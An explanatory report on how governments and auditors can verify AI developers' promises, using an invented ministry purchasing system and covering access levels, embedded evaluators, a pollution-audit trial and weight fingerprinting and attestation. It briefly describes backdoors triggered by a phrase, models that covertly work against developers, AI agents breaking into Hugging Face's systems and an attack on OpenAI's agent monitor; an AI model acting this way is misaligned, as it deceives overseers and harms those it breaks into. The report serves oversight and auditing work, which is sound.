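# Verifying that a powerful AI system does what was promised: how governments and auditors can inspect an opaque machine

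## What is inspected, and what counts as a promise

In AI verification, an outside inspector checks the promises a developer has made about an AI system it built. The inspector is either a government body or an independent auditor. Buyers, regulators and insurers need these checks because they rely on statements from a company that knows far more about its product than they do and profits when the statements sound good. Outside inspection is the usual answer to the same problem with company accounts, aircraft and food supplies. AI poses a further difficulty because nobody, including the developer, can look inside the system and read off how it will behave.

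### Why the system is opaque

Today's most capable systems have a large neural network at their core. A neural network is a program that turns an input (a supplier's letter, say) into an output (a draft reply) through a very long chain of simple arithmetic. The numbers that determine the result are called weights, and a large network has billions of them. Engineers write a training procedure to set these values rather than choosing them by hand. The procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time, over a vast number of examples, until the outputs are good.

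Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that ordinary software, such as a delivery app that lets the customer tip the driver, does what it does because a person programmed it to. He compares training a neural network to growing a plant, where the gardener sets the conditions but can't predict the exact shape. In a conventional purchasing program, an inspector can find the line of code that blocks orders above the spending limit and check whether it is right. A neural network has no such line, and if it respects the limit, it does so through the joint effect of an enormous number of weights.

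Anyone with the file can look at every one of those weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that researchers have a complete description of the network and still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. Their explanation is that some systems are hard to compress into a few rules. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a similarly short list of rules for playing the board game Go well, and the rules left out of any short list still matter a great deal. A system that works across many subjects should be harder to compress than a Go program, because so much of what it has learned is particular facts. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often held by clowns, and in one famous song are red. These facts don't follow from any principle,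 so no summary can replace them. The training procedure itself may take fewer than 100 lines of code, but only because those lines don't include the training data.

Strictly, this shows only that nobody has a short description of a large network, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that one may yet be found. There is some reason to expect partial descriptions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that a network that does well on new inputs must have learned regularities in the world, and that regularity is the same as compressibility. If so, some of what is inside the network should be explainable. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a network has an algorithm in the full sense only if its computation has a short, intelligible description, which would also mean that a far shorter program could reproduce that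 computation.

Researchers at Anthropic identified over 30 million "features", patterns of internal activity that match recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion or more. This is progress, but a catalogue of 30 million entries is not a short description. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, whose scientists advise the United Nations, judged the available techniques inadequate for reliably verifying a system's inner workings to another party. An inspector cannot yet check a promise about such a system by examining its inner workings, and so has to establish exactly what the developer promised and collect evidence for and against it.

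### Auditing, evaluation and verification

People use "verification", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, and sometimes for the same activity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the leading developers, distinguishes them. Verification means determining whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation means measuring or describing a property of a system, or of the organisation that runs it, whether or not anyone has made a claim about that property. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, and then assures others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard.

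Counting how often a system misreads an invoice is an evaluation. Checking the developer's statement that this happens less than once in 1,000 invoices is verification, which may use the same count. An auditor would want the count too, but would also ask who made the statement and what records it was based on. The auditor would then sign a conclusion that outsiders could rely on.

"Verification" has older uses in two other fields. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, notes that arms-control specialists use it for judging whether a party is meeting its obligations, and computer scientists for analysing whether software behaves as expected. Inspecting an AI developer involves both, since the developer's promise is an obligation and often concerns how software behaves. Formal verification is narrower than either and means a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a specification (an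 exact statement of what it must or must not do) for every input in a stated range. Here, "verification" without the word "formal" has the weaker meaning of using evidence to judge how likely a claim is to be true.

### The model, the product and the company

Take an invented case. A ministry licenses a general-purpose AI system to run its purchasing. The system reads requests from departments, invites bids, compares them, awards small contracts and prepares large ones for an official to sign. It handles 200,000 purchases a year. The developer promises:

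- (a) that the system takes an unauthorised action in fewer than 1 of 100,000 cases;
- (b) that it has no hidden preference for any supplier;
- (c) that the system in use is the one the inspector examined.

"The system" could mean the model, which is the network with its weights. It could also mean the product around the model: the standing instructions, the filters on inputs and outputs, the databases it consults and the tools it may operate, such as the ministry's payment software. Other promises are about the company's conduct. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when an inspector examines one of these and draws a conclusion about the whole.

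They describe several ways of making the mistake, all of which could happen at the ministry. The inspector might examine the developer's best-known version while the ministry runs a customised one with wider permissions. The weights might stay the same while somebody connects a new tool or relaxes a filter, which the 2026 paper calls "configuration drift". A model that refuses individual improper requests might still do damage when the product chains dozens of its steps together. Or the ministry's access to the system might be well guarded while the developer stores the weights carelessly, so that an intruder could steal or tamper with them.

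For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the whole company as the main unit of analysis. The ministry doesn't need an audit that broad to check promise (a) alone. But promise (c) is hard to check without one, because the developer's staff control the settings and can change them at any time.

Claims about conduct and equipment also tend to be easier to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists what outsiders could verify now or soon: how much computing power a developer uses and for what, where the machines are, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed its safety-testing protocols. The list does not include tendencies inside the network, such as a preference for one supplier.

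### Turning promises into claims

Starting from checkable claims goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). By then, developers had published many sets of ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders had no way to compare them with what developers did. The paper calls for verifiable claims, which it defines as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments. Its sample promises range from the fairly specific, such as following data-usage protocols that the developer has itself specified, to "we will act in a way that aligns with society's interests". It is hard to imagine what observation would refute the last one. The paper also concedes that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

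A claim is a promise restated so that evidence can count for or against it. Claims about AI systems commonly take five forms, which differ in how far a single observation can confirm or refute them.

One genuine success proves the claim that a system can do X. Failures do not disprove it, because the system might have succeeded with a better-worded request, more time or an extra tool. This makes it easy for developers to prove an ability and hard for inspectors to rule out a dangerous one.

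A single counterexample refutes the promise that a system never does X, but no number of clean tests proves it, because an untested input may be the exception. Auditors can't test every input, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> sequences of just twenty words, and real inputs are much longer. Only a proof that covers all inputs could establish the promise, and such a proof needs an exact specification of X.

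**"It does X less often than a stated rate."** A single observation will rarely prove or disprove this claim. Suppose the ministry's system takes unauthorised actions independently of one another, at a rate of 1 in 100,000, and the ministry should therefore expect two a year. By chance alone, about one year in seven would have none, and about one in 19 would have five or more. A year with none is therefore weak evidence for the promise, and a year with five is weaker evidence against it than it may appear. The rate also depends on which cases are counted, so a rate measured on routine purchases is a poor guide to purchases in which a supplier is trying to trick the system.

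**"This is the system we tested."** A single mismatch between the inspected system and the running one refutes this claim, but a match supports it only for the parts compared and only at the time of the comparison. The claim therefore needs to specify which parts it covers and for what period.

**"We followed this procedure"** is a claim about the past. The inspector cannot go back and watch, so the evidence is logs, documents and what employees say. One documented breach refutes the claim, but even complete records support it only to the extent that they are hard to fake. Even if the claim is true, it does not show how the system behaves, because a developer can follow a poor procedure exactly.

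### What gets lost in measurement

Some promises lose much of their content when they are turned into claims an inspector can test. Nobody can test "the system is safe" until someone has said which harms count, so the developer and the inspector might settle on a list of 2,000 dangerous requests and the claim that the system refuses at least 99 per cent of them. That claim covers much less than the promise. It leaves out every harm missing from the list, dangerous help that the system gives in innocent-looking pieces, and harm that it causes by accident. "Loyal to its user" loses even more. An inspector could test whether the system passes the user's data to others and whether it steers the user towards the developer's own products, but a system that does neither could still flatter its user into a terrible decision.

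Engineers who write assurance cases, which are documented arguments that (for instance) a nuclear plant is safe, use the word "concretion" for replacing a loose claim with a precise one. Brundage and colleagues (2020) list it among the building blocks of such arguments. Somebody has to show that the precise claim is a fair stand-in for the loose one. Otherwise, the developer's marketing department can take a score of 99 per cent on 2,000 requests and call the system "safe".

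A promise that includes a number can still be vague. In September 2024 the Office of the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI product summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading output. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, it also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 per cent. The two figures are equal, so any difference between the claims must depend on what "severe" and "critical" mean.

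To check such a figure, a hospital would have to know what makes an error severe, who decides, and what the 100,000 refers to. The company had by then produced more than 5.4 million summaries. A rate per summary would allow at most 54 severe errors among them, while a rate per sentence would allow many more. The state's investigators found the figures "likely inaccurate". Healthcare Dive reported that the company denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate, so the settlement did not resolve whether the number was accurate. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the settlement requires the company to disclose clearly what such a metric means or have an outside auditor substantiate it.

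### The ministry's three claims

Promise (a) has the same form as the Texas figure and needs the same corrections. "Unauthorised action" has to be defined by a list of actions, such as committing money above the limit without a signature, contacting a bidder outside the tender, or altering a record after the award. "Case" has to mean one purchase, from request to payment. If the developer counted individual steps instead, and a purchase took 40 of them, a rate of 1 in 100,000 steps would mean roughly 1 in 2,500 purchases, or 80 unauthorised actions a year when the ministry thought it had agreed to fewer than two. The claim should also name the population it covers, which for a buyer means its own purchases, including those involving dishonest bidders.

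Promise (b) is a "never" claim about a tendency, and even its counterexamples are hard to recognise. A supplier that wins 70 per cent of contracts may just charge less. A fairer test is to swap the suppliers' names in a set of bids and see whether the award follows the bid or the name. The same network can give different answers to the same input, so the inspector would have to repeat each comparison many times before concluding that a difference is real. The testable claim might then be that swapping names changes the share of awards by no more than a small agreed amount. This is narrower than what the developer promised, because it misses a preference that responds to a phrase in the bid document or one that appears only in the last week of the budget year. The word "hidden" adds another difficulty, because it covers tendencies that the system does not disclose when asked. The inspector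 should record this gap between promise and claim at the start, before anyone has a result to defend.

Promise (c) means that the weights, standing instructions, filters and tools behind every purchase during the contract are the ones the inspector examined, apart from changes the ministry has approved. Checking this requires a way to compare two systems without giving the developer's weights to the ministry. The other two promises depend on this one because the inspector's findings about unauthorised actions and favoured suppliers come from the inspected system. If the developer has since put a different system into service, those findings may not apply to it.

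## Who inspects, and how much they may see

How much an inspector needs to see depends on the promise being checked. An inspector needs little more than a login to count the purchasing system's unauthorised actions, but may need the weights to look for a hidden preference for one supplier. Checking whether somebody has changed the system since the inspection requires records that only the developer holds. Each additional kind of access exposes more of what the developer wants to keep secret, so developers negotiate over access, and the leading ones also choose who inspects them.

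### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access by how far it reaches into the system. It takes the terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" from software testing and adds "outside-the-box" for information about how the developer built and uses the system.

With black-box access, the inspector sends the system inputs and reads the outputs, as a customer does. At the ministry, the inspector could submit invented tenders, some with dishonest bidders, and count how often the system oversteps its authority. With such tests, an inspector can prove that a system can do something, estimate how often it does it, and refute a promise that it never does. The tests reveal very little that the developer keeps secret, because customers already see the outputs.

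Grey-box access adds some of the system's internal signals. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word and then picking one. These probabilities can reveal a preference that rarely shows in the outputs. Suppose the system gives a bid a 95 per cent chance of winning under supplier A's name and a 70 per cent chance under supplier B's. The bid usually wins under either name, so an inspector who saw only the awards would need dozens of repetitions to be sure of a difference. One who saw the probabilities could notice it much sooner. Developers have a commercial reason to withhold the probabilities, since a rival can use them to train an imitation.

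White-box access covers the weights and everything the network computes while running. The inspector can calculate gradients, which show how the output would shift if part of the input changed slightly, and use them to find inputs that make the system fail. The inspector can also fine-tune a copy, which means training it a little further, to see whether it gains an ability that the original never displayed. This kind of access matters most for promise (b) and for any claim that a system lacks a dangerous ability. It also poses the greatest risk to secrecy, because the weights are a file and anyone who copies it has the product.

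Casper and colleagues describe a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, which they say lets the inspector run any analysis on the weights that full access would allow, but not copy them. But if the analysis runs on the developer's machines, the inspector has to trust that those machines used the right weights and returned the real results.

Outside-the-box access means access to training data, source code, internal test results and deployment details. Brundage and colleagues add records of management decisions and interviews with staff. Without such material, an inspector can hardly check a claim like "we followed this procedure". Promise (c) also depends on it, because the logs record who changed which setting and when. The material improves the other tests too. For example, an inspector who learns that the training data included ten years of one region's tender records knows where to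 start looking for a favoured supplier.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It received a version with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one, along with a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Secrets of this sort are hard to contain because people remember them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the inspection team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise what the team may not read. Inspectors also have to protect the information they take away. METR (2026) describes automatic checks on new logins, escalation of security alerts unresolved after 12 hours, and security tests and audits at least once a year. These measures protect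 against intruders but don't address the risk that an evaluator later takes a job with a competitor.

### Are queries enough?

By early 2024, outside auditors of the leading AI systems had mostly relied on queries, which Casper and colleagues argued was not enough. Nobody can test every input, so inspectors have to guess which ones matter, and they miss failures that ordinary tests don't provoke. One such failure is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a system that evaluates bids might favour those containing a certain phrase, and an inspector who never tested that phrase would not discover the preference.

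Queries also don't show which part of a product produced a response. When the system turns down an improper request, the inspector can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request, and the developer could later remove the filter. Good answers prove little if the developer knew the questions in advance, because it could have trained the system to do well on those questions without fixing the fault.

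*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should at least be able to query the system, because the responses are direct evidence of how it behaves. If the system reveals one bidder's price to another during a test, nobody can dispute that it does such things, whereas a worrying passage in the training data may have had no effect on it. Auditors can reuse the same test after the developer retrains the model, or apply it to a competitor's product. They can also test the system before it goes into service, on situations that haven't yet arisen. Querying takes less money and expertise than the alternatives, so auditors can do it often.

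The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur write that queries are not always sufficient, because auditors can't use them to learn what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. They differ from Casper and colleagues over how much access to add beyond queries. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need to see the whole training process, because a procedure meant for many systems can't be tailored to each one. Casper and colleagues want auditors to get deeper access whenever somebody wants closer scrutiny.

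Cen and Alur propose deciding how much is enough in a given case by treating the audit as a statistical test, in which the inspector starts with a presumption and checks whether the evidence overturns it. Suppose the inspector runs 20,000 invented purchases and sees no unauthorised action. If the ministry presumes that promise (a) is true, this result gives it no reason to reconsider. If it presumes the promise is false until the developer shows otherwise, the result is too weak, because a system that erred once in 20,000 purchases, five times the promised limit, would still pass such a test more than one time in three. The presumption therefore determines who has to produce further evidence, as the burden of proof does in court.

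For promise (a), the further evidence could simply be more queries. More queries would help less with promise (b), because nobody knows which inputs would bring out a hidden preference, so the case for seeing the weights and training data is much stronger. Casper and colleagues argue from the known properties of each technique. Experiments that directly compare the two kinds of access appear later in this report, with the methods for examining a system's internals.

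### Levels of assurance

A reader of an audit report needs to know how much the auditors had to rely on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine more of the company. At the highest level, they can rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusion.

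The paper describes level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for all developers near the forefront. At the ministry, a level 1 inspector might test the purchasing system thoroughly but accept the developer's account of how it trained the model and which version is running. Level 2, a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, calls for more non-public information, less reliance on company statements, and a view of risks across the whole company. A level 2 inspector would want to read the change logs and interview the engineers who can alter the settings.

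Brundage and colleagues say that Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and they ask governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for the missing research and for early trials. The top level is so demanding because a dishonest developer could show the inspector a well-behaved system, run a different one at the ministry, and forge the logs. To rule this out, the inspector would need evidence about the running system that the developer could not fake.

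If the scale is right, every AI audit available today relies on some honesty from the developer. This is tolerable when the inspector lists the assumptions, because a buyer can then decide which ones to worry about.

### What an inspector can demand

Inspectors have so far gained most of their access through private contracts. Brundage and colleagues observe that the public rarely sees the terms of these contracts, and that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the inspections. The law gives some inspectors more access than these contracts do.

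In the European Union, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can require a developer to hand over documents and information. If these don't settle whether the developer complies, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk at EU level, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through the developer's software interface or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The provision on access doesn't mention weights, so a developer might contest a demand to retrain a copy of the model.

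California relies more on disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers and lets the attorney general seek penalties for false statements about catastrophic risk. It neither gives the state a general right to test models nor requires developers to hire an outside auditor. State lawyers can also obtain evidence through the courts, which can order a company to produce its records. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general's allegation that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control".

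The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September 2026, is a voluntary one-page agreement. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* reports that the accord does not specify how to carry it out.

None of these helps the ministry directly, because it is not the European Commission and cannot fine anyone. As a customer, though, it can refuse to sign until the contract gives its inspector the access needed to check the three promises. Brundage and colleagues recommend using public purchasing this way, with stronger requirements in fields such as health and defence.

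### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work.

The team has six members. Reuters reported that they have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (how the network's parts fit together). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly object to them as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

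Each closed area limits what METR can check. Evaluators who don't know the architecture will find it harder to analyse the network's internal signals themselves. If they can't see customers' data, they have to estimate real-world behaviour from tests and from the company's internal use. A buyer such as the ministry could partly fill that gap, because it owns the records of its own purchases and can show them to anyone it likes.

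Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, Reuters reported. In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. The second gives them more information and freedom to publish, subject to redactions they can challenge openly. The third adds employee-like access. METR is in the third tier and has the best terms of any evaluator at Anthropic. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is in the first and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. To judge an "independent evaluation" at Anthropic, readers need to know the evaluator's tier.

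OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The agreements differ in their terms and are narrower than METR's with Anthropic. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes six weeks of work on the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception and manipulation in its models. Transluce's evaluators can use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and can read the raw reasoning text these models produce before answering. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

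OpenAI can also ask for the removal of non-public information from the report, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. That second restriction would matter little to the ministry, which buys a released product, but much more to anyone worried about what unreleased systems do inside the company. The full findings on those models go only to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

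The second organisation, Apollo Research, studies whether AI systems covertly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will spend four months examining whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a further term, under which Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

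METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and a scoring system rewards what works. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, analyses the internals of models, mainly to inform OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

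Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves members of the research teams in many cases and can choose which staff they speak to. Mowshowitz calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but he also judges that the arrangement falls short of what Altman pledged. The published terms support that judgment. They may improve, since Transluce and OpenAI intend a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027.

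### What the Gujarat trial found

It is natural to suspect an inspector whom the inspected company has chosen. For pollution audits, economists have measured how much the choice matters.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different scheme. About half of 473 factories were randomly assigned to the new scheme, and the rest kept the old one. In the new scheme, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Other technical staff later repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second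 year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine airborne matter such as soot), whereas auditors under the old system had reported only 7 per cent. Suspiciously many of those auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new scheme were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Average emissions from the factories they inspected then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

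This is unusually good evidence because chance decided which factories got which kind of audit, but it has limits as a guide to AI. The researchers changed several things together, so the trial can't show whether the random allocation of auditors, the central payment or the repeat measurements had the largest effect. A second team can also check a soot reading with the same equipment, but no comparable measurement shows whether a model would work against its developer. That makes a biased AI evaluation harder to expose and perhaps more tempting to write.

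### Who pays and chooses in AI

Anthropic pays Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to evaluate it. Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Brundage and colleagues also want new payment models, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

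The nonprofits avoid the most obvious conflict of interest. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it takes no compensation for its work with developers, although several have given it access and free use of their models. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs. But access can influence an evaluator much as money can. An organisation that exists to study the most advanced models can't do its work if their owners stop giving it access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

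Evaluators have themselves provided some evidence of this. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Reuters reported that they later said their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They also stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. Readers can't tell from the report which sentences would otherwise have been blunter.

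Developers have reasons for wanting control over inspections. Anthropic says that some safety information would help criminals and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI also feared that embedded staff might carry secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Either would protect secrets, but an engineer is likely to say less to an evaluator with a colleague in the room, and there are few qualified evaluators to divide among the companies.

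Inspection is hardest when the information a company wants to keep secret is also the evidence inspectors need. A new training method, for example, may be both a company's most valuable asset and the reason its model deceives people. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports on 5 October, ten days before Anthropic announced METR's terms. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by firms it had not worked with before. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text.

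The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, set out evaluators' own terms in an open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these terms, AI companies should not own, govern or have other significant business with the organisations that evaluate them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Each company should admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should disclose their methods and the limits of their access. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

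Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the letter, thinks the Forum's members fail their own test. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* traces shared funders and a steady movement of staff between evaluators, charities and AI companies. One example is the head of an evaluator who used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. A sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), examines AEF-1, the Forum's published standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman finds that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard does not address the lure of future access.

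These gaps in the rules could let bias in, but they don't show that any evaluation came out wrong. In Gujarat, the researchers could quantify the bias because somebody repeated the measurements. The closest equivalent in AI would be for a second organisation to repeat part of an evaluation without knowing the first result. The letter's call for several evaluators at each company would partly achieve this if two of them examined the same thing. OpenAI has instead given its four organisations different subjects, which allows more to be examined but gives little chance to compare their answers.

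### How few inspectors there are

Even an inspector with no conflict of interest may have too little time and too few staff. The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in began as a two-day visit by three researchers and grew to six days over three visits. Reuters reported that a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data. There was far too much for three people to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones quotes one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

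Small teams can still find a lot when the task is narrow. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. They had a defined target and could tell when an attack worked, whereas the Hugging Face team had to use records the developer selected to reconstruct what many agents had done.

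The ministry's three claims are narrow in this helpful sense, and the ministry can copy more of the Gujarat scheme than the AI companies have. It could draw its inspector by lot from a list of qualified firms, pay a fixed fee from its own budget, and hire a second firm to repeat a random tenth of the tests without seeing the first firm's results. The developer would then have no say in who inspects the system or what they earn, though it would still supply the system they test.

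## Confirming which system is running without exposing secrets

To check promise (c), the ministry has to confirm that the system answering its requests is the one the inspector examined, without seeing the weights of either. Even the inspector may have seen the weights only on the developer's premises.

### Fingerprints

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a public procedure computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 procedure turns a file of any size into 256 binary digits. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single weight among billions gives one that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given fingerprint. Nobody can recover the weights from the fingerprint, so the developer can publish it and still keep the weights secret.

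The inspector should compute the fingerprint on the machine that runs the tests, just before they start. If the developer emailed the fingerprint instead, it could fingerprint one file and let the inspector test another. The inspector should then do the same for everything else promise (c) covers, including the standing instructions, the filters and the tool software.

Standing instructions are short enough that a competitor could guess the wording, fingerprint the guess and see whether the fingerprints match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before fingerprinting it and showing that number only to the inspector. Cryptographers call the result a commitment because it binds the developer to the content without disclosing it.

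A fingerprint doesn't show how large a change is. A small repair to a filter breaks the match as completely as replacing the whole network would, so the contract also needs a procedure for approving new versions.

### Attestation

The inspector's list of fingerprints records what the inspector examined, but the ministry still has to check which system is answering its requests. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about which software and weights it is running. It relies on a "trusted execution environment", a zone inside the processor that shields a program and its data from the rest of the machine and from the owner's administrators. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, note that Nvidia builds this technology into its Hopper and Blackwell AI chips.

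At the ministry, attestation could work as follows:

1. When the developer's machine starts, the hardware fingerprints the software it loads into the protected zone. That software then fingerprints the weights.
2. The ministry sends the machine a random number that it has never used before.
3. The hardware puts the random number, the fingerprints and a newly created encryption key into a report. It signs the report with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
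4. The ministry checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and the fingerprints against the inspector's list.
5. If everything matches, the ministry encrypts its purchase requests with the key from the report.

The random number stops the developer from reusing a report from a day when it ran the approved system. The encryption key ties the report to the software that handles the requests, since only the software in the protected zone can read them. The ministry could program its computers to send nothing until they receive a valid report.

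The protection slows the service slightly. Cai and colleagues measured this on a model with 8 billion weights running on one chip. With 64 requests at a time, total output fell by about 3 per cent and the wait for the first word grew by 16 per cent. A larger model spread over many chips may lose more speed. The researchers consider adoption the main obstacle, because providers have to install the right equipment and agree to issue the reports.

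### What the ministry still has to trust

With attestation, the ministry relies less on the developer's honesty and more on the chip manufacturer's. The manufacturer has to keep its signing keys secret and build chips without backdoors. Anyone who stole a signing key could forge valid-looking reports that a machine is running the promised system when it is running a different one.

The ministry also has to trust the software. A report identifies the program in the protected zone, but that program could be written to send every hundredth request to a different model elsewhere. Someone has to read the code before its fingerprint goes on the approved list, and Cai and colleagues think this requires open-source components. Databases and payment tools outside the zone need separate checks.

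Physical security is hard to judge from a distance. The developer or its cloud provider keeps the machines in its own building and could open them and tamper with the wiring. In *AI Verification: Infrastructure for Prosperity, Governance, and Peace*, Ben Harack (2026) judges that confidential computing, the industry's name for these techniques, is probably good enough for commercial models. He adds that nobody designed it to withstand a great power. The ministry's purchasing probably counts as a commercial case.

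### Comparing answers with a reference copy

If the developer won't provide attestation, the inspector can check the system's answers for signs of a different model. This requires a reference copy of the approved model that the inspector can run. Anyone can download a copy of an openly published model, but the ministry's model isn't openly published, so the inspector would have to run the copy under guard, perhaps on the developer's premises, after checking its fingerprint.

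Simple tests of a model's answers don't reliably show which model is running. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of two small models, with each model set to always choose the most probable next word. The answers never matched exactly, probably because different chips and software handle the arithmetic differently. Asking a model what it is reveals its family at best, and a provider can instruct it to give another name. Other researchers had trained a program to recognise models by their style, and it told different models apart about 98 per cent of the time. When Cai and colleagues tried this method on compressed versions of the same model, which store each weight with fewer digits to save money, it did no better than guessing.

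Zhu, Ye and colleagues make a finer comparison in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). They put each question to the service once and to the reference copy 100 times. They score each answer based on how likely the reference model is to produce its words, then rank the service's answer among the other 100. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so its ranks over 100 questions should spread out evenly. If they bunch together, that suggests the service is running a different model.

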